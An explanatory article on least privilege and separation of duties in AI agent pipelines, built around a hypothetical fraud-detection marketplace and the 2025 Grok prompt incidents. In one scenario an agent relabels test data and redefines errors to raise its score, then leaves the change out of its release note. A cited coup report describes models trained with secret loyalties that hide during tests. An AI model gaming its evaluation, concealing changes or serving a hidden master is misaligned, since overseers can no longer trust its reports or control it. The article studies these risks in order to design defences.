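# Separated roles and least-privilege credentials for AI agent pipelines

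## The pipeline, its agents and the terms of access control

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what in a system. Two of its rules come up constantly with AI agents. Least privilege means that an account gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Separation of duties means that no single party may hold all the powers needed to complete and conceal a harmful act. People wrote both rules decades ago for human staff and ordinary programs. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands or using other systems. It does not fit neatly into either group, because it takes instructions much as an employee does but logs in as a program does.

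Agents now do much of the work in machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is the chain of steps from collecting data to publishing a model or its output, and its operator is the person or organisation that controls it and is responsible for what it does. The quickest way to set up a pipeline is to give all its agents one account with every permission any step could need, so that work doesn't stall over a missing permission. But any agent using that account can write the training data, approve the resulting model and release it, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who is responsible for what.

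### How much of the work agents do

Coding agents' success rates change within months, so any figure needs a date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers how far coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of task. OpenAI put it at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI still describes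 humans as central to AI development, though some of its researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs.

These are a leading lab's estimates of its own agents, so they apply only loosely to an ordinary company. Retraining the same model every week is probably easier than most of what OpenAI measured, since the steps repeat and most of the code already exists. Failed attempts also matter for access control, because an agent that finishes only one serving task in four unaided still needs a credential that reaches the serving code for every attempt. How much damage a bad attempt can do depends on what else that credential gives access to.

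### A weekly retraining, step by step

An online marketplace might retrain its fraud-detection model every week, because fraudsters change their methods and an older model misses the new ones. The model scores every order, and the checkout blocks orders that score above a set threshold.

At the start of the week, an agent pulls recent orders from the order database and labels each one as fraudulent or honest. Most of the fraud labels come from chargebacks, in which a buyer's bank reverses a payment. A chargeback can arrive weeks after the order, so the agent has to choose how long an order must go without a complaint before it counts as honest. The agent also removes duplicates and test orders, then writes the finished set to the training store. Whoever chooses the labels strongly influences what the model will treat as fraud.

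Next, an agent starts a training job on rented machines. It picks settings such as the learning rate, watches the error curve and restarts the job if a machine fails. The job produces a candidate, which is a specific model version, with its data, code and settings, proposed for release.

An agent then evaluates the candidate on orders that the training job never used, counting the fraudulent orders it lets through and the honest orders it blocks. The agent also runs the current model on the same orders, since a candidate that catches 80% of fraud could be better or worse than the current model. A careful evaluation also splits the counts by country or account age, because a model with a good average can still block nearly every first-time buyer.

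An agent then compares the evaluation results with the policy, which contains the written rules a model must meet to be released and the instructions that govern its behaviour in use. The marketplace's policy includes a limit on the share of honest orders blocked and the blocking threshold itself. The agent records a yes or a no for that particular candidate. If the candidate is approved, an agent copies it to the live servers, points the checkout at it so that it scores every order on the site, and watches for errors, ready to switch back.

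Changing the policy falls outside the weekly cycle. Before the holidays, for instance, the marketplace might decide to tolerate more blocked orders in return for less fraud. An agent with the right permission can make this change by editing one file, and it is easy to overlook as a separate act because the weekly schedule doesn't list it.

A power is the ability to do one consequential act in the pipeline. The marketplace has six: write training data, train, evaluate, change policy, approve and publish. Three people are responsible for the agents. Ana leads machine learning and wants each new model out on time. Ben owns risk, so he answers for both the losses from missed fraud and the complaints from blocked customers. Chen administers the cloud accounts. At first, all the agents share one account, retrain-bot, which Chen set up in an afternoon and which holds all six powers.

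### Identities, credentials, permissions and roles

An identity is the account under which other systems recognise a person, program or agent. Ana's account is one identity, and retrain-bot is another. Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. The paper calls an identity that can receive permissions a "principal" and describes it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". It calls a principal that several individuals use a "protection group". The marketplace's retrain-bot is a protection group whose members are agents, so the cloud provider's log can show that retrain-bot published a model on Tuesday, but not which agent did it.

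A credential, such as a key, password or token, proves an identity to a system. The credential for retrain-bot is a key file on the machine where the agents run. Anyone who copies the file can act as retrain-bot, from anywhere, until Chen cancels the key. This risk has long been known, and Saltzer and Schroeder describe passwords with an expiry date or a usage count, so that a compromised password is useful only for a while.

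A permission is one form of allowed access. Reading the training store is one permission and writing to it is another. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can give to an identity. Chen could define a role called "trainer" that covers reading the training store, starting training jobs and saving candidates, and then assign it to whichever agent does the training. When Chen edits the role, the change applies to every identity that holds it. This is convenient but risky, because any unneeded permission in the role also goes to all of them.

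Powers and permissions do not match one to one, which causes a good deal of confusion. Publishing at the marketplace requires at least two permissions, one to copy a file to the live servers and one to change the setting that names the current model. A single permission can also carry several powers. If the training data and the policy file are in the same storage folder, write access to that folder lets a role both write training data and change policy, whatever the role is called.

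For this reason a list of assigned roles understates what an identity can do. Effective access is a fuller measure that covers everything the identity can do, including through roles it can take on, rights it can grant and storage it shares. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on up. Chen, a marketplace administrator, is assigned none of the six powers but can grant any role to any account, including Chen's own, and so could gain any of them with one command.

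### Why a narrow account can still break the second rule

At the marketplace, least privilege means, for example, that the agent preparing data can read orders and write to the training store but cannot access the live servers, and that its credential expires when the weekly job ends. Separation of duties means, for example, that the agent that trains a candidate cannot also approve it. A pipeline can have either one without the other, as two arrangements show, although people often treat them as the same idea.

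Suppose Chen replaces retrain-bot with an account that can only train the fraud model and approve candidates for that model. The account cannot read customer messages, change the policy or publish, and its credential lasts an hour. It meets the standard of least privilege because every permission serves the task Chen assigned. But an agent using the account approves its own candidates, and the account's limits don't stop it from approving a bad one.

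Suppose instead that Chen separates the duties by creating two accounts, each with its own key, one to train models and one to approve them. Neither account can do the other's job, but the training account can also read every message between buyers and sellers, and the approving account can also change prices across the site. A thief with either key cannot both build and approve a model, but can still do serious harm that has nothing to do with fraud detection.

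Least privilege limits an account to the permissions its task needs, while separation of duties governs which duties a task may combine. Least privilege doesn't test whether those duties belong together, so a badly defined task produces an account with the same flaw. In practice the two rules depend on each other, because excess permissions tend to undermine separation. If the training account has unneeded write access to the file where approvals are stored, an agent using that account can record an approval itself, and the second account no longer provides any protection.

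### Where the two rules come from

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protecting stored information. One is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they say little about malice in making the argument. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, because fewer programs have it. At the marketplace, an investigator who finds a bad entry in the training store has to audit every agent in the pipeline if they can all write there, but only one if no other agent can.

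Another of the eight principles is separation of privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to an observation by R. Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command. Separation of privilege is closely related to separation of duties, but it requires two parties to agree to a single act, such as Ana and Ben both approving publication, while separation of duties divides a sequence of acts, so that one party trains and another approves. A pipeline can use both. Saltzer and Schroeder add that their principles are not absolute rules and work best as warnings, so a violation calls for a careful look.

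The commercial version came from David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security work had concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error in their records, which accountants had long done by dividing a transaction among several people. Buying something involves authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. When a different person does each step, the records have to agree with one another and with the goods on the shelf. Someone who does all four can pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed, and the books will still balance. An agent that labels the data, trains on it and reports its own test results is in much the same position.

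Clark and Wilson also wrote that, to enforce this, a computer must keep a list tying each user to the programs that user may run and the data those programs may change. The person who certifies a program must not be able to run it. At the marketplace, whoever certifies the evaluation script would not run it on candidates. They conceded that the scheme fails if employees collude, and suggested assigning people to tasks at random so that conspirators could not count on getting the roles they needed.

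Both rules now appear in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of security measures that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-53. The catalogue is now at version 5.2.0, last modified in May 2026, according to *Access Control* from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and then set up system access to match. NIST adds in its discussion of the control that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. At the marketplace, this means that Chen should not control the logs of what Chen grants. NIST also advises looking across whole sets of systems, since a violation can span several.

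Control AC-6, on least privilege, limits users and processes acting on their behalf to the access necessary for their assigned tasks. One of its optional extensions, AC-6(8), fits agents well. It bars software an organisation selects from running with higher privileges than the person running it. NIST notes that people may otherwise indirectly gain privileges they were never assigned. For example, a junior analyst on Ana's team gains such a privilege if she has no right to publish but can ask retrain-bot to do it. FedRAMP applies this extension to all software except what an organisation has explicitly documented.

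The wording of AC-5 has two gaps. The organisation chooses which duties to list, so it can easily satisfy the control with a short list. The requirement also refers to the duties of "individuals", whereas AC-6 covers processes acting for users. On a literal reading, the marketplace could write down that Ana builds models and Ben approves them, give each of them a separate login, and satisfy AC-5 while retrain-bot does both jobs on their behalf. NIST's discussion of AC-5 mentions dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", which supports a stricter reading. For a pipeline run by agents, only the stricter reading requires any real separation of duties.

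## Why one operator holding every stage weakens accountability

Accountability for an act requires a named party who must explain it, a record that this party cannot rewrite, and someone else who can refuse the act or impose consequences for it. A pipeline can produce good models for months without any of these, but they start to matter when a model does harm and people want to know why, because whoever ran the pipeline knows the most about it and may be hurt by explaining what happened.

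Accountability weakens when one account or one small team inside the operator controls the data, the training, the policy and the publication. In one sense, every pipeline still has a single operator. The marketplace answers to its customers for whatever its agents do, as it should, however it arranges their accounts.

### What a single holder can do to a test result

Suppose the marketplace tests a candidate on past orders that include 200 frauds, and the candidate catches 140 of them, or 70%. In 50 of the 200 cases, the chargeback took more than 30 days to arrive. Those frauds are harder to spot, and the candidate catches only 10 of them. An agent using retrain-bot then changes the labelling rule so that an order counts as honest after 30 days without a complaint instead of 60. The change has a legitimate purpose, because a shorter wait gives fresher data, but it also relabels the 50 slow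 cases as honest. The test set now has 150 frauds, and the same model catches 130 of them, so its score rises to 87%.

As a side effect, the change makes the 10 slow frauds that the candidate blocked look like honest orders blocked by mistake, which counts against the candidate under the marketplace's policy. An account that can also change policy can avoid this by redefining a mistake, for instance by counting a blocked order only if the buyer complains, which fraudsters seldom do. Since the same account also publishes, the agent can put the 87% in the release note and leave out the rule change.

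An agent pursuing a better score could do all of this without anyone lying at any step. Ben would notice if he kept his own count of chargebacks, because he would get 200 instead of 150. When one account has every permission, there is no second count to compare with the first.

When Ben asks who changed the rule, the log shows only retrain-bot. Ana never asked for the change, and Chen only set up the account. If the agent overwrote the old labels, as its write access allows, the 70% may no longer exist anywhere. Ben can still object, but the account can publish the model without him, so his objection comes after the checkout has started using it. Cancelling the agent's credential prevents its next mistake, but an agent has no salary or career to lose, so any consequences have to fall on a person or the company.

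### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI built the chatbot Grok and runs it on Musk's social network, X. In 2025 Grok's behaviour changed abruptly several times because someone had changed its instructions. Most of these changes involved the system prompt, a text that an operator places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A system prompt is part of a pipeline's policy, and an edit to it can take effect at once, without retraining or a new model to test. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt is where someone would go to change a chatbot's output very quickly.

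In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user posted screenshots of a prompt that told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as VentureBeat reported. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He did not name the employee, but said the person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

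xAI deliberately left its prompts open to users, so outsiders could read the instruction, but they could not check who wrote it, whether Musk knew, or what review xAI normally required. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. He was right to ask, because blaming one employee explains who made the edit but not who gave a single employee the power to make it.

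Babuschkin took the episode as proof that the system was working. He was partly right, because open prompts did lead to a quick correction. But the users who caught the problem saw the change only after it was live and had no power to refuse it.

For several hours on May 14, Grok answered unrelated questions on X, including ones about a baseball player's salary and HBO's name change, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer noted that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before issuing a statement. The statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had circumvented its existing code review process for prompts.

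If someone could bypass the review and still change the live prompt, then the review was only a custom, and at least one person had access that it did not limit. xAI did not name the person or say how they made the change. Outsiders could not get a reliable answer from Grok either. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, Grok's reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the topic, but its reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci was that someone had, and it included the alleged text. A model's account of its own instructions is poor evidence either way. Someone also deleted many of the offending replies within hours, which removed part of the public record.

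xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

### The missing text in July

Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting from users. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. On July 9, Musk said that the bot had been too compliant with users' prompts and so open to manipulation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes the fuller account that the Grok team gave later. The team traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. It said that it had since removed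 some outdated code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the new prompt. Both explanations can be true, but Musk's puts more of the fault on users than the team's, which puts it on xAI's own software.

xAI also identified the lines it held responsible, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply just like a human. xAI said that it had found these lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and observing whether the behaviour changes.

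Anyone could now compare this account with the prompts on GitHub, and the two did not match. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The blogger John Gruber (2025) noted that publishing prompts had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after May, and that it evidently didn't publish all of them.

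This doesn't prove that xAI hid anything. The outdated code may have added the lines to Grok's instructions from somewhere other than the file xAI was publishing, in which case the public copy was accurate but incomplete. Willison attributed the discrepancy to xAI updating the repository by hand, and said it should have updated automatically whenever a new prompt went live. But outsiders could not tell whether the omission was an oversight or concealment, and they could not repeat the ablation without the full instructions and the version of the system that had misbehaved. Their only source for what went wrong was xAI, the party at fault.

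At other times, the repository did let outsiders check xAI's changes. On July 15, xAI explained two further problems, both with the newly released Grok 4. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought about a subject, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts and put the changes on GitHub, where people could read them, as Willison (2025) showed. But outsiders could check only the edits xAI chose to publish, and The Decoder noted that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods (how it trains the model to behave as intended).

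### What became of the promises

For a while, xAI kept its promise to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the repository covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and some other uses. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no such openness at xAI's larger rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The company then stopped updating the published prompts. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, showed updates that month to several other projects but none to the prompts since November 18, 2025. The company released new models during the gap. Forkast reported that Grok 4.5 came out with no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and how it was tested, and Grok 4.6 was available in a popular coding tool by August 14, according to Tech Dev Notes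 (2026). It seems unlikely that the prompts stayed the same for about ten months and across those releases, so the public copy was probably out of date. In May 2025, the researcher Renée DiResta had warned that publication might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. The updates did lapse, though nothing public shows that embarrassment was the reason.

The other two promises are harder to judge because both concern the inside of the company. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), dated July 21, lawmakers asked Musk which checks xAI had put in place since May. In July, nearly a day passed between the update and the pause in Grok's replies, and a team monitoring around the clock should have been able to act faster. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a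 meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had not answered the institute's survey, so such a team could exist without outsiders knowing, but a promise to the public is worth little if the public can't find out whether it was kept.

It also became less clear who was responsible for keeping the promises. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that an investor group later complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's filing to go public left out the exodus of xAI's cofounders after the deal. When the people who made a commitment leave, it remains in force only if someone else has explicitly taken it over.

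In July 2026, an outside security researcher reported that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) explains that the uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards without customers installing anything, which suggests that the company had changed something on its own servers. An operator that can make such changes without telling customers can also introduce a fault that way.

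### Secret control of a powerful model

People noticed the Grok edits because the edits were clumsy and made the chatbot bring up South African politics when someone asked about baseball. A more careful person would aim for a slant that appeared only in relevant conversations, or would train it into the model, where no user could read it in a prompt.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers a much more serious version of this. It observes that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a leader no longer needs those people's consent, and this check on power disappears.

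They describe several ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and gain an unmatched advantage in planning, weapons or hacking. Or someone with control over training could build in a secret loyalty, so that the model behaves normally in tests and everyday use but serves one person at critical moments. If governments and armed forces then adopted the model, the loyalty would spread with it, and a model that helped to train its successors might pass the loyalty on to them.

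No one person in a pipeline should therefore be able to secretly direct a powerful model's training or instructions. Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers set public rules for how their models behave, guard against tampering by their own staff as well as outsiders, and have models audited for hidden loyalties. These measures are partly meant to restore the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders, by making sure that a harmful instruction has to pass through people who would recognise it.

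The argument about coups depends on AI systems much more capable than the Grok of 2025, and on audits poor enough to miss a well-hidden loyalty. Readers who doubt either point will worry less about coups. Requiring another person's approval for a change doesn't have to give more people the chance to steal or misuse a dangerous model, because the approver doesn't need a copy of the model or the ability to make changes alone. The argument also doesn't imply that a fraud model threatens the state. The Grok case adds modest but useful evidence. At a prominent AI company, by its own account, someone bypassed review to change a widely used model's instructions within three months of an earlier unapproved change.

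### Many hands, one boss and slower releases

Splitting up the work could make accountability worse. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and often nothing any one of them did seems bad enough to deserve the blame. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, poor safety design and slow responses to complaints all contributed, and different people were responsible for each.

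The same could happen at the marketplace, even if everyone does their job correctly. Suppose a new model blocks nearly every first-time buyer, leaving thousands of customers unable to buy anything. The data owner followed the labelling rule, the training owner used the data as supplied, the evaluator ran the listed tests, and the approver confirmed that the results met the policy.

The usual reply is to give each power one named owner, who answers for how it is used even when an agent does the work. This helps a great deal with single acts. If Ben owns the policy, he has to explain why a model that blocks newcomers could meet it, and he cannot simply blame the agent. Named ownership helps less when harm comes from a combination of acts, because every owner can give a good explanation of their own part. Somebody must therefore also answer for the overall result, and the marketplace itself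 is answerable to customers for it.

The objection is also a weaker argument for a single account than it seems. Many actors already share the retrain-bot account, and its log doesn't distinguish between them. Splitting the account would at least show who did what. The opposite failure, placing all the blame on one person, deserves as much attention. In February 2025, xAI blamed one unnamed employee for a prompt change, which left open who was responsible for the missing review. A named owner of the permission to change the prompt would have had to answer that question.

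Separate roles may mean little if one executive commands everyone who holds them. If Ana, Ben and Chen report to the same chief executive, who wants the model out by Friday, their three approvals may amount to one decision. Large AI companies have versions of this problem. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The Institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

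Separating roles still helps when one executive has authority over everyone who holds them, because the executive has to ask those people to act. Each of them may refuse, resign or tell someone outside, and the request leaves a trace that a quiet edit from a single account would not. This protection weakens as agents replace people. An agent in the approval role may well refuse a bad request, but an executive who controls its instructions can rewrite them to remove the refusal. So at least one power to stop a release should belong to someone the executive can't instruct or easily dismiss, such as a board member or an outside assessor. Without that, separate roles protect a company from its staff much better than they protect anyone else from its leadership.

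Separation also takes time. This hardly matters for the weekly retraining, where a four-hour wait for Ben to approve a candidate is about 2% of the week. It matters more in an emergency, such as when a fraud ring finds a gap on a Saturday and waiting four hours for permission to lower the blocking threshold could be expensive. People who maintain prompts face this pressure constantly, because they edit them to patch problems as they appear. According to Platformer, Drew Breunig found many such patches, which he called "hotfixes", in the 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

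If an operator makes every small fix slow, its staff will look for a way around the process. The February edit at xAI shows the temptation, since by Babuschkin's account the employee thought the change would help. A sensible compromise is to let one person restore an earlier version that others have already approved, but require a second person for anything new. The marketplace could then switch back from a bad model in minutes. It would still have to wait for Ben before lowering the threshold on that Saturday. That delay is a real drawback, but the marketplace can reduce it by having someone on call at weekends who can approve changes in Ben's place.

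## Deciding which powers must be held apart

Splitting a pipeline takes people and time, so the operator has to choose which powers to separate. Giving each of the marketplace's six powers to a different person would require six people for a model that three now look after. Separating the wrong powers would cause delays and still leave the marketplace open to the same harm.

### A conflict table for the marketplace

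For a small pipeline, the procedure takes about an afternoon. The team lists the powers, every identity that can use each power, and the person who controls each identity. It then takes the powers two at a time and asks what one person with both could do without anyone else noticing. If the answer is a real harm, the team marks the pair as a conflict and describes the harm in a sentence, because someone will eventually ask for an exception and whoever decides will need to know what the rule is for.

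Six powers make 15 pairs. At the marketplace, ten of them conflict.

| Powers one person has | What that person could do |
|---|---|
| Write training data, train | Add orders that teach the model to pass one seller's frauds, and train on them before anyone else sees the data |
| Write training data, evaluate | Relabel the test orders so that a weak candidate scores well |
| Write training data, change policy | Loosen the definition of fraud in the labels and the release rules together, so that the two still agree |
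| Write training data, approve | Slant the data, then accept the model that results |
| Train, evaluate | Train on the test orders, or repeat the tests until the candidate passes |
| Train, change policy | Lower the required score to whatever the candidate reached |
| Train, approve | Accept their own candidate despite poor results |
| Train, publish | Submit one model for approval and release a different one |
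| Change policy, publish | Put a new blocking threshold live before anyone reviews it |
| Approve, publish | Release any candidate, whatever the tests found |

Most of the table follows from the rule that nobody should check what they built. Writing data and training help build a candidate, while evaluating, setting policy and approving are checks on it. In *L3M*, a system for running agents with limited authority, Amazon researchers Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to agents that improve software. They want someone other than the agent to hold the evaluation criteria, because an agent that can change its own evaluator can raise its score by changing what is measured.

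The marketplace can allow the other five pairs. Ben may evaluate, set policy and approve, because he has no candidate of his own to favour. He could still carelessly approve a bad model, but he could do that even if approving were his only power. Letting a data writer or an evaluator publish also adds little to the harm they can already do, as long as someone else trains and approves. A company with more staff, or a more dangerous model, could reasonably treat some of these pairs as conflicts too.

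A quick way to cross-check the table is to use the accountants' division of duties into authority, custody and accounting. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, advises them to consider separating the three. At the marketplace, approving a model is authority, looking after the data and the model is custody, and measuring the model's performance is roughly accounting. Comparing the table with these categories reveals most of the conflicts but misses those within a single category, such as the conflict between writing data and training.

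### Counting the people who can do everything

A conflict table covers pairs of powers, but an operator also needs to know how many people would have to cooperate to get a bad model through the whole pipeline. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines this requirement precisely. A policy specifies n permissions that together are enough to complete a sensitive task, and a number k, where 1 < k ≤ n. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k users has all n permissions between them.

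If perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u has, the policy holds when, for every choice of k − 1 users,

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

The left side combines the permissions of the k − 1 users, and ⊉ means that the combined set doesn't contain everything on the right. Smaller groups need no separate check, since removing a user never adds a permission. In practice, the operator looks for the smallest group that has every permission on the right and checks that it has at least k users. For the marketplace, the six powers can serve as the permissions, so n is 6. Setting k to 2 requires only that no user can do everything alone.

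Suppose first that all the agents run under one account that Ana controls. Ana then has all six powers, so the smallest group is Ana alone. The count is 1, and the policy fails.

Chen then creates five agent identities. Ana controls four of them, which write data, train, evaluate and publish. Ben controls the fifth, which changes policy and approves. Covering all six powers takes all five accounts, so counting accounts would give a reassuring 5. But Ana and Ben together control all five, so counting people gives at most 2. The count is still 1, because Chen can grant any role and so can collect all six powers without asking anyone.

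Finally, the marketplace requires a second person to confirm each of Chen's grants. Nobody can now get all six powers alone, but Ana and Ben have them together, and Chen could get them with one willing colleague. The count is 2 and the policy holds. But if Chen can create a spare account and confirm grants with it, or switch off the confirmation rule, the count returns to 1. NIST calls this kind of approval dual authorisation and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

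### Tracing accounts to people, and the power to assign roles

The count fell from 5 to 2 when it covered people instead of accounts. According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), this matters more with agents because they can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", which a human cannot do. If Ana's training agent requests a release and her approval agent grants it, the log shows approval from a second account, but Ana has approved her own model.

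The operator has to decide who controls each agent. A sensible test is who can rewrite the agent's instructions, replace the model behind it or copy its credential. Sometimes more than one person can. If Ana writes an agent's instructions and Chen runs the machine that stores its credential, either of them could use the agent's powers, so the operator should count those powers as held by both.

The number fell from 2 to 1 because Chen has the right to assign roles. Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another, but anyone who can assign roles can obtain every other permission. The operator therefore has to work out each person's effective access before applying the formula, and an audit can later measure that access. Access gained through shared storage counts too, as in the incident involving the coding tool Cline.

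The right to assign roles is itself a power, and it belongs in the conflict table because it conflicts with all six others. NIST tells organisations to monitor who receives privileged roles and any changes to the roles themselves. Better software only partly removes the problem. In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues proved that no agent can grant authority to itself, and that an agent never starts with more authority than the agent that created it. Their guarantee for the whole tree of agents doesn't cover grants that a human changes later, so an operator that adopted such a system would still have to monitor anyone who can change those grants.

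### Why a count of 2 is not enough

Even with a second person confirming Chen's grants, Ana still writes the data, trains on it, evaluates the result and publishes it. She can't approve a candidate, but Ben decides from test results that her own agent produced. If she trains on the test orders, Ben will see an excellent score and have no reason to refuse. Ana's four powers break four of the ten rules in the conflict table, although the policy with k = 2 holds.

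The count can't catch this because a separation policy sets the size of a team without referring to individual steps (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005, *Beyond Separation of Duty*). The operator can add the missing rules in the same notation. To separate training from evaluating, a policy lists those two permissions and sets k = 2, so that no single person may have both.

Li and colleagues apply both kinds of rule to Clark and Wilson's example of buying goods. The four steps must involve at least three people, and nobody may both order and pay. In one arrangement they examine, Alice checks deliveries and pays, while Bob orders and checks invoices. This keeps ordering and paying separate but breaks the first rule, because only two people cover all four steps. Ana's marketplace has the opposite problem. It meets the minimum count but allows a forbidden pair, so an operator needs to check both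 rules.

Moving evaluation to Ben, and data and publishing to an engineer who doesn't report to Ana, would clear all four of Ana's conflicts and leave her with only training. A bad release would then require Ana, Ben and the engineer to cooperate, or Chen and one colleague willing to confirm the grants.

### Roles that exclude each other

Most access-control systems can't enforce a k-of-n policy directly. Instead, they offer mutually exclusive roles, where nobody may have both roles in a pair. The marketplace could make "trainer" and "approver" mutually exclusive, and the system would then refuse to make Ana an approver while she is a trainer. A more general version names a set of roles and a limit t, and nobody may have t or more roles from the set.

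Checking a k-of-n policy can take far more work than checking exclusive roles. To check exclusive roles, a program goes through the users one at a time and counts each person's roles. To check a k-of-n policy, it has to search for groups whose combined permissions cover the task. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. For that bank, a check with k = 2 means looking at 40,000 people. With k = 3, it can mean looking at about 800 million pairs, and with k = 4, more than ten trillion groups of three.

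This difficulty hardly affects the marketplace, which has a handful of people and k = 2, so a short script can check the policy directly every time a role changes. A large company that wants to require three or four people for each release has a stronger reason to use exclusive roles, but these roles also create a problem.

Exclusive roles separate powers only if each role contains the permissions people think it does. Suppose someone adds approval permission to a role called "on-call", which Ana also has. She doesn't have the approver role, so she breaks no rule, but she can now approve her own candidates. To rule this out, an operator has to check every combination of roles that a person could legitimately have, and ten roles allow 1,024 combinations. Li and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete, even when the rules exclude only pairs of roles and the policy requires only that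 no single person can do everything.

They suggest using a SAT solver, a program that solves logic puzzles, which handles most practical cases quickly. The operator needs to run it only when the contents of a role change, not every time someone joins or leaves. Newer access-control models don't avoid the difficulty. Tan and Ray (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, studied one that can base access on attributes of users and files, and found its safety problem coNP-complete too, under mild assumptions. Their algorithm was much faster than brute force, but realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case. For a small pipeline, it is simpler to put each power in exactly one role. The role names then match what people can do, and making two roles mutually exclusive does separate their powers.

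### Static and dynamic separation

The separation described so far is static, meaning the operator fixes in advance who has which permissions. Under dynamic separation, a person may be able to do any step, but only one step on any given candidate. The system must therefore record who did what on each candidate. Dynamic separation suits small teams, because Ana can approve Ben's candidate one week and Ben can approve Ana's the next.

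*ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may use, separates writing from publishing. In its governed mode, no one may publish a document version they wrote, even if they are a reviewer. The design enforces this rule in the interface that changes a document's status, not in the screens people use, so a faulty or altered app can't skip it. Such a rule still depends on knowing who controls each account. If Ana controls both the authoring and publishing accounts, the account names differ and the check passes.

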